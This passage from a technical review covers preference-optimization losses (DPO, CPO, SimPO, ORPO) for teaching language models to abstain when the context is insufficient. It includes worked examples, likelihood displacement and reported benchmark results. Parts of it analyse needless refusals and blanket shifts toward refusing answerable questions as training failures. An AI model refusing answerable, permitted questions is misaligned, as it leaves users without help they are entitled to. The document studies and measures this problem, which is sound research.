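3. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of comparisons, puts the probability that someone prefers y⁺ to y⁻ at σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)). Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response, but it is the same for both responses and cancels.
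4. Put the model in training in place of π\*, and look for the weights that make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. This amounts to minimizing the DPO loss.

The language model therefore doubles as its own reward model, and training needs only a fixed set of pairs.

The first step also shows that a smaller β allows the model to move further from its reference. *DB3 Team's Solution For Meta KDD Cup' 25* (2025) describes an entry to a question-answering contest that scored a correct answer 1, a wrong answer −1 and "I don't know" 0. If r were this score and β were 0.1, the ideal model's log-probability for "I don't know" would rise by 1/0.1 = 10 relative to a wrong answer, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. With β = 1, it would multiply them by only 2.7.

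The DB3 team trained on both answer pairs and refusal pairs. Each pair records only which response is better, not by how much. The pairs would have been the same if the penalty for a wrong answer had been 5 points instead of 1. With labels like these, a developer who worries more about false answers than needless refusals has to express that another way, such as by choosing how many pairs of each kind to include.

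The Bradley–Terry model also assumes noisy judgments, in which people sometimes prefer the response with the lower reward. In abstention data, the preferred response is chosen by a rule and is always the refusal when the context is insufficient. No finite reward gap fits these preferences perfectly, so the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, and the developer has to decide when to stop training.

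### What a training step does

The gradient of the loss is the direction in which changing the model's weights would raise the loss fastest, and each training step moves the weights the other way. For DPO it is

∇L = −β × σ(−margin) × [∇ log π(y⁺|x) − ∇ log π(y⁻|x)]

The term in square brackets raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor σ(−margin) scales this update. It is 0.50 at the start of training, falls to 0.31 when the margin reaches 0.8, and rises to 0.69 if the margin drops to −0.8. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs the model gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this factor.

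For abstention data, this weighting can amplify labeling errors. Suppose a judge overlooked the answer in a passage, so that a pair wrongly prefers the refusal. As the model gets better at recognizing sufficient contexts, it will tend to rank the answer above the refusal, contrary to the label. At a margin of −3, the mislabeled pair has a weight of 0.95, about twenty times the weight of 0.05 for a correctly labeled pair with a margin of 3.

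### A worked example

In this example, one question appears in two contexts, and β is 0.1. With the sufficient context, the answer starts with a log-probability of −6 and the refusal with −4. With the insufficient context, they start at −7 and −5. The table shows these values and two possible results of training. In the first, the model learns to use the context. In the second, it raises the refusal's log-probability by 4 and lowers the answer's by 4 in both contexts.

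| Model | Context | Answer | Refusal | Refusal's lead | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Sufficient | −6 | −4 | 2 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Before training | Insufficient | −7 | −5 | 2 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Uses the context | Sufficient | −3 | −9 | −6 | 0.8 | 0.371 |
| Uses the context | Insufficient | −12 | −2 | 10 | 0.8 | 0.371 |
| Refuses more everywhere | Sufficient | −10 | 0 | 10 | −0.8 | 1.171 |
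| Refuses more everywhere | Insufficient | −11 | −1 | 10 | 0.8 | 0.371 |

For the model that uses the context, the log-probability of the chosen answer in the sufficient pair went up by 3 and that of the rejected refusal went down by 5. The difference is 8, so the margin is 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 and the loss is −log σ(0.8) = 0.371. In the insufficient pair, the log-probability of the chosen refusal went up by 3 and that of the rejected answer went down by 5, so the margin and loss are the same.

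The blanket shift does just as well on the insufficient pair. On the sufficient pair, however, the chosen answer fell by 4 and the rejected refusal rose by 4, so the margin is −0.8 and the loss 1.171. The mean of the two losses is 0.771, which is worse than the 0.693 of the untrained model. (A log-probability of 0 means certainty, so this is the largest such shift possible here.)

The difference shows in the column for the refusal's lead, which is its log-probability minus the answer's. The lead is 2 in both contexts before training and 10 in both after the blanket shift, so neither model distinguishes the contexts. Only the model that uses the context has different leads, −6 and 10. In signal detection terms, this model has gained separation between the two contexts, whereas the blanket shift has only moved the threshold.

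This doesn't depend on the particular numbers. The loss curve flattens as the margin grows, so a blanket shift always raises one pair's loss by more than it lowers the other's. In the example, the insufficient pair's loss falls by 0.322 and the sufficient pair's rises by 0.478. Adding the blanket shift to a model that already uses the context would change its margins to 1.6 and 0 and raise its mean loss from 0.371 to 0.439. A blanket shift toward answering raises the loss by just as much. Balanced mirrored pairs therefore reward reading the context and penalize a blanket shift in either direction.

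But DPO measures every shift from the reference model, so balanced pairs don't correct a tendency the model already had. The two leads averaged 2 before training and still average 2 after the successful training. If the model had learned less, it might have ended with leads of 1 and 3, distinguishing the contexts slightly but still favoring the refusal in both.

### What breaks the balance

Training on refusal pairs alone removes this protection. In the example, the blanket shift and the model that uses the context both have a loss of 0.371 on the insufficient pair. Without the sufficient pair, the loss does not distinguish between them, and refusing everywhere is easier to learn. Unequal numbers of the two kinds of pair have the same effect, but milder.

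*Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) describes this danger for SFT. It draws on a set of 36,480 mathematics problems that other researchers had made unsolvable, for example by deleting key information. The target response was a bare "I don't know", so fine-tuning on the original set would have taught the model to always respond that way. The SFT baseline's training set therefore includes written-out reasoning for 23,056 unanswerable problems and adds more than twice as many answerable ones.

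Training on both kinds of pair isn't enough if something other than the context reveals the label. Without mirroring, for example, a model can raise the probability of the refusal for obscure-sounding questions and of the answer for ordinary ones, and reach a loss of 0.371 on both kinds of pair without using the documents. Mirroring removes the cue in the question's wording, but the instructions in the prompt must also match. In the mathematics experiment, a teacher model wrote the reasoning for the unanswerable problems under instructions that allowed it to abstain. The researchers then replaced those instructions with the ordinary prompt they used for the answerable problems, so that permission to abstain couldn't act as a cue.

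A less obvious loophole appears when the chosen and rejected answers are different texts. Microsoft's Phi-4 is a useful comparison because it was trained to admit ignorance on questions asked without any documents. According to the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), the training pairs favored a correct answer over a refusal for every question the model sometimes got right, and a refusal over a wrong answer for every question it sometimes got wrong. Many questions could produce both pairs, and ranking the correct answer first, the refusal second, and the wrong answer last satisfies both.

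For Phi-4, that ranking is the goal. When there are documents, the same ranking lets a model prefer the chosen response in each pair without reading the documents. In the worked example, suppose the rejected response in the insufficient context is a wrong answer. If a model raises the log-probability of the correct answer by 4, lowers that of the wrong answer by 4 and leaves that of the refusal unchanged in both contexts, each pair has a margin of 0.4 and a loss of 0.513. The model has learned which answer is true but not whether the context supports it. This can lower the training loss, but it probably helps little with new questions, where the model doesn't know the true answer.

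The Australian pairs close this loophole because the same reference answer is preferred in one context and rejected in the other. DTA's odd choice to reject the true answer when neither the model nor the passages contain it has the same benefit, because the fixed ranking fails on those pairs too.

Even with well-made pairs, the calculation covers only the loss on the training data. A model that can't find the relevant difference between two contexts may still become more cautious on tasks it could have done. *The Reasoning Trap* trained a model on tool pairs in both directions. The model invented fewer tools, but its score on tasks where it had the right tools also fell.

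### Losses without a reference model

Sun and colleagues print the loss for DTA with plain log-probabilities and no reference term:

L = −log σ( τ [log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)] )

Here τ replaces β. They call this the standard DPO loss, so they may have omitted the reference model only to simplify the notation. As written, though, the loss differs from DPO. With τ = 0.1, the sufficient pair in the worked example would start with a loss of 0.798, because the refusal's log-probability is wrongly higher than the answer's by 2, and the insufficient pair would start at 0.598. The sufficient pair would get more weight in the gradient, so this loss would also reduce the model's initial tilt toward refusing, which DPO leaves in place.

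DTA's objective adds two more terms. One is an SFT loss on the chosen response, because Sun and colleagues found that DPO mainly made the rejected response less likely, rather than making the chosen one more likely. The other trains a small extra output to predict which of the four knowledge groups a question belongs to, which they hope helps the model recognize the limits of its knowledge.

Other researchers have dropped the reference model on purpose. The three main variants are CPO, SimPO and ORPO.

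**CPO.** Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, developed this loss for machine translation:

L = −log σ( β log π(y⁺|x) − β log π(y⁻|x) ) − log π(y⁺|x)

CPO replaces DPO's reference model with a uniform model that gives every response the same probability, so the reference terms cancel out of the loss. This saves the memory and time needed to run a second model. The loss also includes a likelihood term, the same as the SFT loss, which keeps the model close to the preferred responses. When a 13-billion-parameter model was trained to translate from English, CPO raised its average score on one quality measure from 82.66 to 85.74, while DPO lowered it to 82.07. Removing either part of the CPO loss reduced the gain, and adding the likelihood term to DPO improved DPO's results too.

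**SimPO.** Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, divide each log-probability by the number of tokens in the response, written |y|:

L = −log σ( (β/|y⁺|) log π(y⁺|x) − (β/|y⁻|) log π(y⁻|x) − γ )

The constant γ is a target margin, so the chosen response must lead by more than γ before the pair's weight drops below one half. Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2.0–2.5 and a γ of 0.5–1.5. They object that DPO rewards a change from the reference model even if the trained model still ranks the rejected response higher. After DPO training on a set of general chat preferences, the chosen response had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs.

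**ORPO.** Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, started from a weakness of SFT. They fine-tuned a small model on only the chosen responses of a dialogue dataset and found that the rejected responses became more likely as well, since nothing in the SFT loss pushes them down. ORPO adds that push:

L = −log P(y⁺) − λ log σ( log [odds(y⁺) / odds(y⁻)] )

P(y) is the exponential of the average log-probability per token, and odds(y) = P(y) / (1 − P(y)). The first term is a likelihood term, and the second is a contrast term that λ scales down. In the main experiments, λ was between 0.1 and 0.25.

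(*RainbowPO* (2024) sums up the family resemblance: SimPO has no reference model, like CPO, normalizes by length, like ORPO, and adds a margin.)

### Why the variants treat a short refusal differently

Suppose a hypothetical model, in some context, begins an answer 98% of the time and a refusal 2% of the time. The refusal is a fixed sentence of ten tokens. Once the model has started it, the rest is practically certain, so the whole refusal has a log-probability of about −4. The answer has 50 tokens and can be phrased in many ways, so each token after the first has a log-probability of −0.5, for a total of about −24.5. The refusal is therefore far more likely than this particular answer, even though the model almost never refuses.

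The table gives the weight that each loss would put on its contrastive part at the start of training, if the pair preferred the answer and if it preferred the refusal. (It assumes β = 0.1 for DPO and CPO, and β = 2 and γ = 1 for SimPO. For ORPO it leaves out λ.)

| Loss | Reference model | Divides by length | Likelihood term | Weight if answer preferred | Weight if refusal preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
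| DPO | Yes | No | No | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| CPO | No | No | Yes | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| SimPO | No | Yes | No | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| ORPO | No | Yes | Yes | 0.56 | 0.44 |

CPO's contrastive term has no reference model or length normalization, so it scores the refusal well above the answer. It therefore pushes nearly eight times as hard toward answering as toward refusing, even though the model hardly ever refuses. If the answers were single words and the refusal a full sentence, it would push harder toward refusing. DPO avoids this bias at the start of training because it subtracts the reference model's log-probability, which includes the same penalty for phrasing.

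Dividing by length removes most of the imbalance, since the per-token averages are −0.40 for the refusal and −0.49 for the answer. Length normalization also mattered most in Meng and colleagues' tests, where removing it cut one model's win rate on a chat benchmark from 21.5% to 11.9% and made its outputs long and repetitive.

However, the average log-probability per token is a poor measure of whether a model will refuse. In the example, the refusal has the higher average, although the model chooses it only 2% of the time. That choice depends almost entirely on the first token, which has a weight of one tenth in the refusal's average but only one fiftieth in the answer's. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) points out that the factor 1/|y| also appears in SimPO's gradient. With β = 2, raising the refusal's total log-probability by 1 changes the margin by 0.2, while raising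 the answer's by 1 changes it by only 0.04. SimPO may therefore act mostly by raising or lowering the refusal's log-probability.

Dropping the reference model also removes the part of the objective that explicitly keeps the model close to its earlier behavior. Meng and colleagues found that SimPO models still stayed reasonably close to their starting point, which they credit partly to a small learning rate and varied data. They warn that a model could in principle reach a low loss and still degenerate. Abstention data is often narrow, with one refusal sentence repeated thousands of times, so their result on varied chat data may not apply.

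The likelihood term makes the chosen response more likely in absolute terms, which the contrast alone doesn't guarantee. But it protects less well than the contrast against a blanket shift toward refusing in every context. In the worked example, the likelihood term averages 5.5 before training, 2.5 for the model that uses the context, and 5.5 again for the model with the blanket shift, because the refusal's gain in one context cancels the answer's loss in the other. Only the contrastive part of the loss is higher for the blanket shift than for no training. In CPO as printed, the likelihood term pushes the chosen response up with a strength of 1, and the contrast with a strength of at most β, or 0.1. ORPO also scales its contrast down, so both should behave a lot like SFT with a correction.

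### Comparisons on unanswerable questions

Two experiments with questions about images compare several of these losses for abstention. Zhu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *MoHoBench*, collected 12,158 questions that an image can't answer, such as why the elephants in a photo have gathered by the water. They paired honest responses from two OpenAI models with dishonest ones from the models they had tested, and mixed in an equal amount of RLHF-V, a general dataset of human corrections, to prevent over-refusal. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, applied the same four training methods to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which Zhu and colleagues had also trained, and to two newer InternVL3 models. They used 10,000 training examples and tested the models on 900 questions from the benchmark. Without any added instruction to refuse, the correct-refusal rates were:

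| Training | InternVL3-2B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 26.6% | 34.7% |
| SFT | 87.7% | 90.3% | 94.9% |
| ORPO | 83.9% | 87.3% | 94.2% |
| DPO | 40.4% | 31.1% | 88.7% |
| SimPO | 20.0% | 27.7% | 38.9% |

ORPO ended up close to SFT on all three models, as its likelihood term would suggest. On the smallest model, 27.9% of responses after SFT and 33.2% after ORPO contained both refusal language and an attempt to answer, compared with 2.1% after DPO. DPO produced more of these mixed responses on Qwen2.5-VL-7B (24.1%), where it raised refusals the most.

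Zhu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with SimPO, and the model's refusal rate rose from 28.9% to 99.6%, so the SimPO result in the table doesn't show that the loss is too weak to teach abstention. The two studies used different judges and question samples, but the untrained model scored similarly in both, so those differences can't explain a gap of 60 points. The training data and settings such as the learning rate, β and γ are more likely causes. Meng and colleagues say that tuning these settings is crucial for all such losses, so neither study's ranking should count as a ranking of the losses themselves.

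The methods differed more consistently in how well models explained their refusals. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate, from 1 to 10, the reasons models gave for refusing. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 6.99 before training, 6.20 after DPO, 5.44 after SimPO, 3.69 after ORPO and 3.10 after SFT. DPO also scored higher than ORPO and SFT on the other two models. Models trained with a likelihood term in the loss seem to have been better at learning to refuse than at learning to explain why.

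Neither experiment can determine which loss improves separation, because all the benchmark questions are unanswerable. The training data in *MoHoBench* also lacks pairs that prefer an answer to a refusal, and RLHF-V doesn't supply them because its pairs prefer a corrected answer to the original one. Suresh and colleagues tested their models with "Explain what is in the image", and none refused for any of 176 images, so the models don't refuse everything. But this request is easy and worded very differently from the benchmark's questions, so a model could pass by recognizing the wording and still refuse harder questions that can be answered from the image.

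## When the margin grows but the chosen answer does not become likelier

The DPO margin depends on how much the chosen response's log-probability changes compared with the rejected response's. It can therefore grow while both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected response's log-probability falls more. The lost probability goes to responses outside the pair.

Suppose a hypothetical model has passages about other kinds of horse armor and must say how many armor points the copper kind provides. The training pair prefers a refusal to "8 armor points", and β is 0.1. The last two columns show possible results of training:

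| Response | Before training | Refusal gains | Refusal loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal (chosen) | 30% | 90% | 10% |
| "8 armor points" (rejected) | 20% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Other wrong numbers | 50% | 9.1% | 89.9% |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.505 | 0.505 |

In the last column, the refusal's log-probability falls by 1.10 and the rejected answer's by 5.30, so the margin is 0.1 × 4.20 = 0.42. The margin is the same in the column where the refusal becomes more likely, because the refusal also ends up 100 times as likely as the rejected answer there. But the model in the last column gives neither response in the pair about 90% of the time. It has learned to avoid the number 8 and gives other wrong numbers instead.

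Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define it as a drop in the average log-probability of the chosen responses even as training lowers the loss. It is benign if the probability goes to responses that are just as good, such as a differently worded refusal, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

### Where the probability goes

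Razin and colleagues showed that displacement can occur even when a model is trained on a single prompt with one-token responses. Their prompts asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and several forms of "Yes" were among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was harmless because variants such as "yes" gained probability.

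Their explanation involves the vectors inside the model. A language model turns the text so far into a vector and scores each possible next token by how well the token's own vector lines up with it. Training on the pair moves the text's vector in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never".

Suppose each token has only two coordinates, one for agreement and one for plainness, with "Yes" at (2, 1), "No" at (−1, 1) and "Never" at (−2, 0). Then "No" minus "Never" is (1, 1), and a step in that direction changes the scores of "Yes", "No" and "Never" in proportion to 3, 0 and −2. The score of "No" rises relative to "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains on both. The more the chosen and rejected responses have in common, the more of the chosen response cancels out of the difference.

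For longer responses, Razin and colleagues used the vectors that the model computes along each response to score how similar the two responses in a pair are. They sorted the pairs in a general chat dataset by this score and trained on groups of 512 pairs. The chosen responses' probability fell more in groups where the two responses were more similar, and it rose for the least similar pairs. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other didn't predict the fall.

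*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes another cause, the squeezing effect. Pushing down an unlikely token sends most of the freed probability to whichever token was already the most likely. Suppose the next token has a 90% chance of starting a wrong answer, a 7% chance of starting a refusal, and a 3% chance of starting the rejected response. A training step of size 1 that only pushes the rejected token down changes these to 96.2%, 3.3% and 0.5%. The refusal loses more than half of its probability because the step raises the other tokens' scores in proportion to their current probabilities, so the wrong answer's score rises far more than the refusal's.

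DPO also pushes up the refusal's probability, and in this example the two pushes together would raise it to 17%. But after the first token where the two responses differ, the pushes act at different points in the text and no longer offset each other. Because the model uses the same weights everywhere, each push also affects predictions elsewhere.

Ren and Sutherland tracked log-probabilities in models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. During DPO, the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses fell, as did those of rephrasings of each. The log-probability of the text made up of the model's most likely token at each step rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data, so training reinforced output that was already likely, whether or not anyone preferred it.

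Later work has found similar patterns elsewhere. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) followed 500 examples and saw DPO lower the log-probability of the preferred code even after SFT had raised it. *ACPO* (2026) concerns models that work with images, and it tracks each response's implicit reward, which is β times its change in log-probability. Under standard DPO, the chosen responses ended at about +2 and the rejected ones at −25, so nearly all of the margin came from pushing responses down. (The +2 means that the chosen responses were still likelier than before training. They had fallen from an earlier peak, which isn't displacement by Razin and colleagues' definition.)

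Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) prove in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* that the loss itself also permits displacement. The DPO loss also follows from an objective that penalizes departures from the reference model only on the responses in the dataset, not on all possible responses. The best solution to that objective cuts the probability of every response in the dataset to at most 37% of its original value, provided that some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward. For a refusal pair, that outside response could be the same refusal in different words, so the result alone doesn't establish that the model will answer instead of refusing.

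### Which abstention pairs are at risk

Razin and colleagues tested the practical effect on safety refusals, using DPO solely to train models to refuse unsafe requests. They sampled two responses from a model for each request and preferred a refusal to a response that complied. The models already refused often, so for over 70% of the requests both responses were refusals, and the researchers had to mark one refusal as preferred over the other. After training, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT.

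Pairs of one refusal and one non-refusal tended to have lower similarity scores than pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals. When the researchers kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores, refusal rates rose instead of falling. This is encouraging for abstention data, because a refusal pair by definition contrasts a refusal with an answer.

Displacement could do more damage to a model's answers than to its refusals, because the two responses in a pair that compares answers can be very similar. DTA includes pairs that prefer the reference answer to a wrong answer, and "4 armor points" and "8 armor points" differ by a single token. In many Trust-Align pairs, the better answer differs from the worse one in a claim or a citation. The number of good alternatives also matters. A factual question usually has one right answer, but there are many acceptable ways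 to refuse. According to *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), earlier studies found that DPO tends to hurt performance on mathematics and reasoning, where only a few responses are correct.

Squeezing poses a separate risk for refusal pairs. Both the Australian refusal pairs and DTA's use the reference answer as a rejected response, though the model would rarely have given it in those contexts. Squeezing is worst when the rejected response is already unlikely, and it could shift probability to the wrong answer the model would have given anyway. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for models that work with images. It attributes the problem to "easy negatives", where the loss is already small but the push on the rejected response is still too large. DTA's other rejected responses come from the model itself, so they should cause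 less squeezing.

Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to run SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer unlikely. ChatGPT preferred the resulting model to one with ordinary SFT in 47% of comparisons before DPO and 69% after four passes of DPO. With Claude as the judge, the share rose from 47% to 60%. For abstention data, this would mean first teaching the model to give unsupported answers and needless refusals, which is risky if DPO then fails to suppress them enough. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) instead changes the optimizer, so that the pushes on rejected responses grow less in the directions where the loss curves most sharply.

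### Adding an SFT term

A more common safeguard is the SFT term that DTA adds to the DPO loss:

L = L_DPO − λ log π(y⁺|x)

Here λ is the weight of the SFT term, which breaks the tie in the horse-armor example. With λ = 1, the total loss is 1.90 before training, 0.61 if the refusal becomes likelier, and 2.81 if it becomes less likely, so displacement now gives a higher loss than no training.

In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, adding the SFT term prevented the drop in refusals, although filtering the pairs raised refusals more. Running SFT as a separate stage before DPO isn't a substitute for that term. The code experiment had such a stage, but the preferred responses still became less likely, and Ren and Sutherland found that more SFT before DPO made this decline worse.

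*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) studies a length-normalized form of DPO with an SFT term. The term largely kept the chosen responses from becoming less likely, but the model still lost ability on tasks that the training didn't target.

### Removing each term from Divide-Then-Align

DTA gives the SFT term a weight of 1. Sun and colleagues retrained RAAT without each part of the loss in turn, and with SFT alone on the chosen responses. The false-refusal rates and separations below are again calculated from the published precision and recall. Abstention F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of unanswerable questions that the model refused and the share of its refusals that were right.

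| Training | Correct-refusal rate | False-refusal rate | Separation | Answerable questions answered correctly | Abstention F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (RAAT) | 0% | 0% | – | 70.2% | 0 |
| Full DTA loss | 65.0% | 21% | 1.19 | 63.7% | 63.3 |
| Without the SFT term | 3.5% | 0.6% | 0.73 | 54.6% | 6.7 |
| Without the DPO term | 78.6% | 54% | 0.69 | 38.8% | 55.7 |
| Without the classification term | 62.4% | 19% | 1.18 | 63.5% | 62.6 |
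| SFT alone | 80.7% | 56% | 0.72 | 37.4% | 56.0 |
| SFT alone, with examples in the prompt | 53.1% | 16% | 1.08 | 63.1% | 57.9 |

(The paper's prose puts the drop in overall accuracy without the SFT term at 63.7% to 38.8%, but its table has 64.1% to 37.1%.)

Without the SFT term, the model refused only about 47 of the 3,000 questions, so its separation of 0.73 is very uncertain. The share of answerable questions it got right is more informative. It fell from 70.2% before training to 54.6%, and refusals account for less than one point of that drop. The rest comes from questions that the model answered correctly before training and incorrectly afterward, even though every training pair for these questions preferred the correct answer.

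Displacement would produce this pattern, in which wrong answers replaced correct ones and the refusal didn't appear either. But the absence of the refusal has a simpler explanation: RAAT never abstained, so the refusal started out very unlikely, and DPO may have raised its probability too little for it to appear. The refusal rate alone doesn't show whether that probability rose or fell. In either case, the loss could improve without the model learning to abstain.

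Without the DPO term, the model has the opposite problem and refuses over half of the questions it should answer. Ren and Sutherland's experiments suggest why: SFT on one prompt's response also makes that response more likely for other prompts in the training set. In DTA's data, the same "I don't know" text is the target for thousands of questions, so training on each of them may make it more likely for the others too, including questions the model should answer. Unlike the SFT term, the DPO term directly makes the refusal less likely for those questions, because DTA pairs each of them with a rejected "I don't know".

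The SFT term therefore seems to make refusal available as a response, while the contrast limits where the model uses it. Separation is about 0.7 with either term missing and 1.19 with both. That gap is well beyond sampling error, so combining the terms does more than strike a compromise between a model that refuses too little and one that refuses too much. Sun and colleagues also found that results generally improved as they increased the SFT term's weight. But these too are single runs, all from one starting model.

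### Cases that do not fit

The last row of the DTA table counts against this account. Sun and colleagues took the model trained with SFT alone and put three worked examples in its prompt, one showing a proper abstention and two showing correct answers. Its false-refusal rate fell from 56% to 16% and its separation rose to 1.08, without any contrastive training. The difference between this model and the one trained with the full loss is about what sampling error alone could produce. Before SFT, RAAT refused nothing, with or without these examples.

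So the model did have to be able to refuse first, but something other than the contrast could limit when it refuses. SFT may have taught the model more about when to refuse than its refusal rates alone suggest, or the model may have picked up the distinction from the examples in the prompt. DTA still has advantages. It refuses 65.0% of unanswerable questions, compared with 53.1%, while getting almost the same share of answerable ones right. Its attempted answers are correct 65.5% of the time, compared with 58.1%, and it needs no examples in the prompt. A fairer comparison would give DTA the same examples.

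An SFT term isn't always necessary either. Zhu and colleagues used SimPO without one and taught Qwen2.5-VL-7B to refuse nearly every unanswerable image question. The model already refused some of these questions before training, so SimPO didn't have to introduce refusal. This could also explain why Song and colleagues were able to train Trust-Align's models with plain DPO. Their prompt gives the refusal sentence and tells the model to use it. With that prompt and two examples, Llama-2-7b refused every question on ASQA before training, and Llama-3-8b refused over 98%.

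Trust-Align is a harder case for the claim that the contrast limits refusals. Song and colleagues trained nine models in three ways: with SFT on the chosen responses, with DPO on the pairs built from the worst half of the faulty responses, and with DPO on the worst quarter. The averages on ASQA are:

| Training | Correct-refusal rate | False-refusal rate | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 44.2% | 18.7% | 0.76 |
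| DPO, worst half | 56.2% | 27.3% | 0.80 |
| DPO, worst quarter | 54.2% | 24.9% | 0.81 |

Here, DPO on the worst half raised the rates of both correct and needless refusals for seven of the nine models compared with SFT. Separation rose for four models and fell for five. Llama-3-8b, a typical case, made 46 more correct refusals after DPO than after SFT, but also 73 more needless ones. Song and colleagues call the lower answer rate favorable because the models attempt fewer questions for which they lack information. On ASQA, though, most of the change looks like a shift in the refusal threshold.

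One model, Llama-3.2-3b, behaved as expected from the DTA results. Its false-refusal rate fell from 21.2% with SFT to 11.0% with DPO, and its separation rose from 0.84 to 1.03, although its correct-refusal rate also fell. On QAMPARI, separation rose by 0.33 for this model and 0.40 for Qwen-2.5-3b, but by an average of only 0.03 for the other seven models.

DPO still beat SFT on Song and colleagues' combined measure in 26 of 27 comparisons, but the gain didn't always come from better refusals. For Llama-3-8b on ASQA, the combined score rose from 66.5 to 69.2 even though the refusal score fell by 0.6 points. The citation score rose by 7.3 points and the answer score by 1.6. This pattern is consistent with Trust-Align's data, in which many pairs compare two answers.

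The composition of the pairs may also explain why DPO limited refusals in DTA but not in Trust-Align. In Trust-Align's pairs, the rejected response is always an answer when the context is insufficient. When the context is sufficient, it is a refusal only if the model that supplied the mistakes had refused. Before Song and colleagues ranked the mistakes by severity, refusals made up 31% of the faulty responses to answerable questions. The other 69% were answers, so pairing them with a preferred answer did not directly discourage needless refusals.

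## The wording and length of the refusal

None of the losses above contains the probability that a model will refuse. They contain the log-probability of one particular refusal, word for word, which has two parts:

log π(refusal text | x) = log P(refuse | x) + log P(this wording | refuse, x)

A refusal can be worded in thousands of ways, so any exact wording may be unlikely even when the model is almost sure to refuse. Training on a fixed sentence, or template, moves probability from the other wordings to that one. The loss can therefore fall because the model refuses more often or because it uses the template more often when it refuses.

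Changing only the wording of refusals can lower the DPO loss more than refusing more often. Suppose a model refuses half the time when the context is insufficient, and one refusal in a thousand uses the template. If it switches to the template for all its refusals without refusing more often, the template's log-probability rises by 6.91. With a β of 0.1 and no change in the rejected answer's log-probability, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.406. If the model instead keeps its old wording but refuses 90% of the time, the template's log-probability rises by 0.59 and the rejected answer's falls by 1.61, so the loss falls only to 0.589.

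Mirrored pairs limit this effect because the template is the rejected response when the context is sufficient. If the hypothetical model also refused half the time when the context is sufficient, and adopted the template in both contexts, its mean loss would rise to 0.752. But the model could use the template only when the context is insufficient and word its needless refusals differently, so the pairs would not directly penalize them. The penalty on the template probably carries over to similar wordings to some extent, as it did in Ren and Sutherland's experiments.

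### Summing over many refusals

To measure the tendency to refuse apart from the wording, one can add up the probabilities of many refusals. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, do this for safety refusals:

P_refuse(x) = Σ π(y|x), summed over all y in S

The summed probability of the refusal phrasings in a list S can reveal a change before it appears in the model's responses. When Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on ordinary instructions mixed with safety refusals, the refusal probability for a request to describe how a hurricane forms reached about 10% in the early and middle phases of training. At that level, the model would still have answered if it always picked the most likely token.

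The same measure could determine whether training without the SFT term made refusals more or less likely, which DTA's refusal rates did not show.

Most entries on the list are openings, and some extend others. For example, the list includes both "I'm not able" and "I'm not able to provide you with". If 40% of a model's responses start with the shorter phrase and three quarters of those continue with the longer one, the sum is 40% + 30% = 70%, even though only 40% of responses match. Dropping every entry that extends another fixes this. The entry "No," is a reasonable sign of refusal when someone asks for help with a crime, but it can also begin a correct answer to a yes/no question about a document, such as whether a judge must dismiss a juror who knows the defendant.

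Lu and colleagues use the sum to monitor training, not as a loss. The abstention methods covered so far mostly avoid the problem of multiple wordings by training on only one wording.

### Templates and exact matching

In DTA, Sun and colleagues use "I don't know", which describes the model's knowledge. This suits their data, where the model should refuse only if neither the context nor its memory provides the answer. For Australian court judgments, Maniyar and colleagues use the template "Given context is not sufficient to answer", which describes the documents and can be true even when the model knows the answer. Song and colleagues also use one fixed sentence in Trust-Align. Like Maniyar and colleagues, they put it in the prompt, so a model can copy it before any training.

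Maniyar and colleagues tested how the prompt's instruction to use the template affects refusals. They asked Llama 3.2 1B each of 150 questions twice, once with the question's own passage and once with a random one. With the instruction, the model refused 87.3% of the time with random passages and 53.2% of the time with the right ones, a separation of 1.06. They then removed the instruction and left the rest of the prompt unchanged.

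With the right passages, the model now almost always answered. With random passages, it stopped using the template, but many of its responses still said that the information was missing. A typical one was "The context does not provide the specific expenses mentioned in the question." The paper's wording is ambiguous, but 79% of the responses to random passages seem to have been of this kind, and the rest seem to have been invented or assumed answers.

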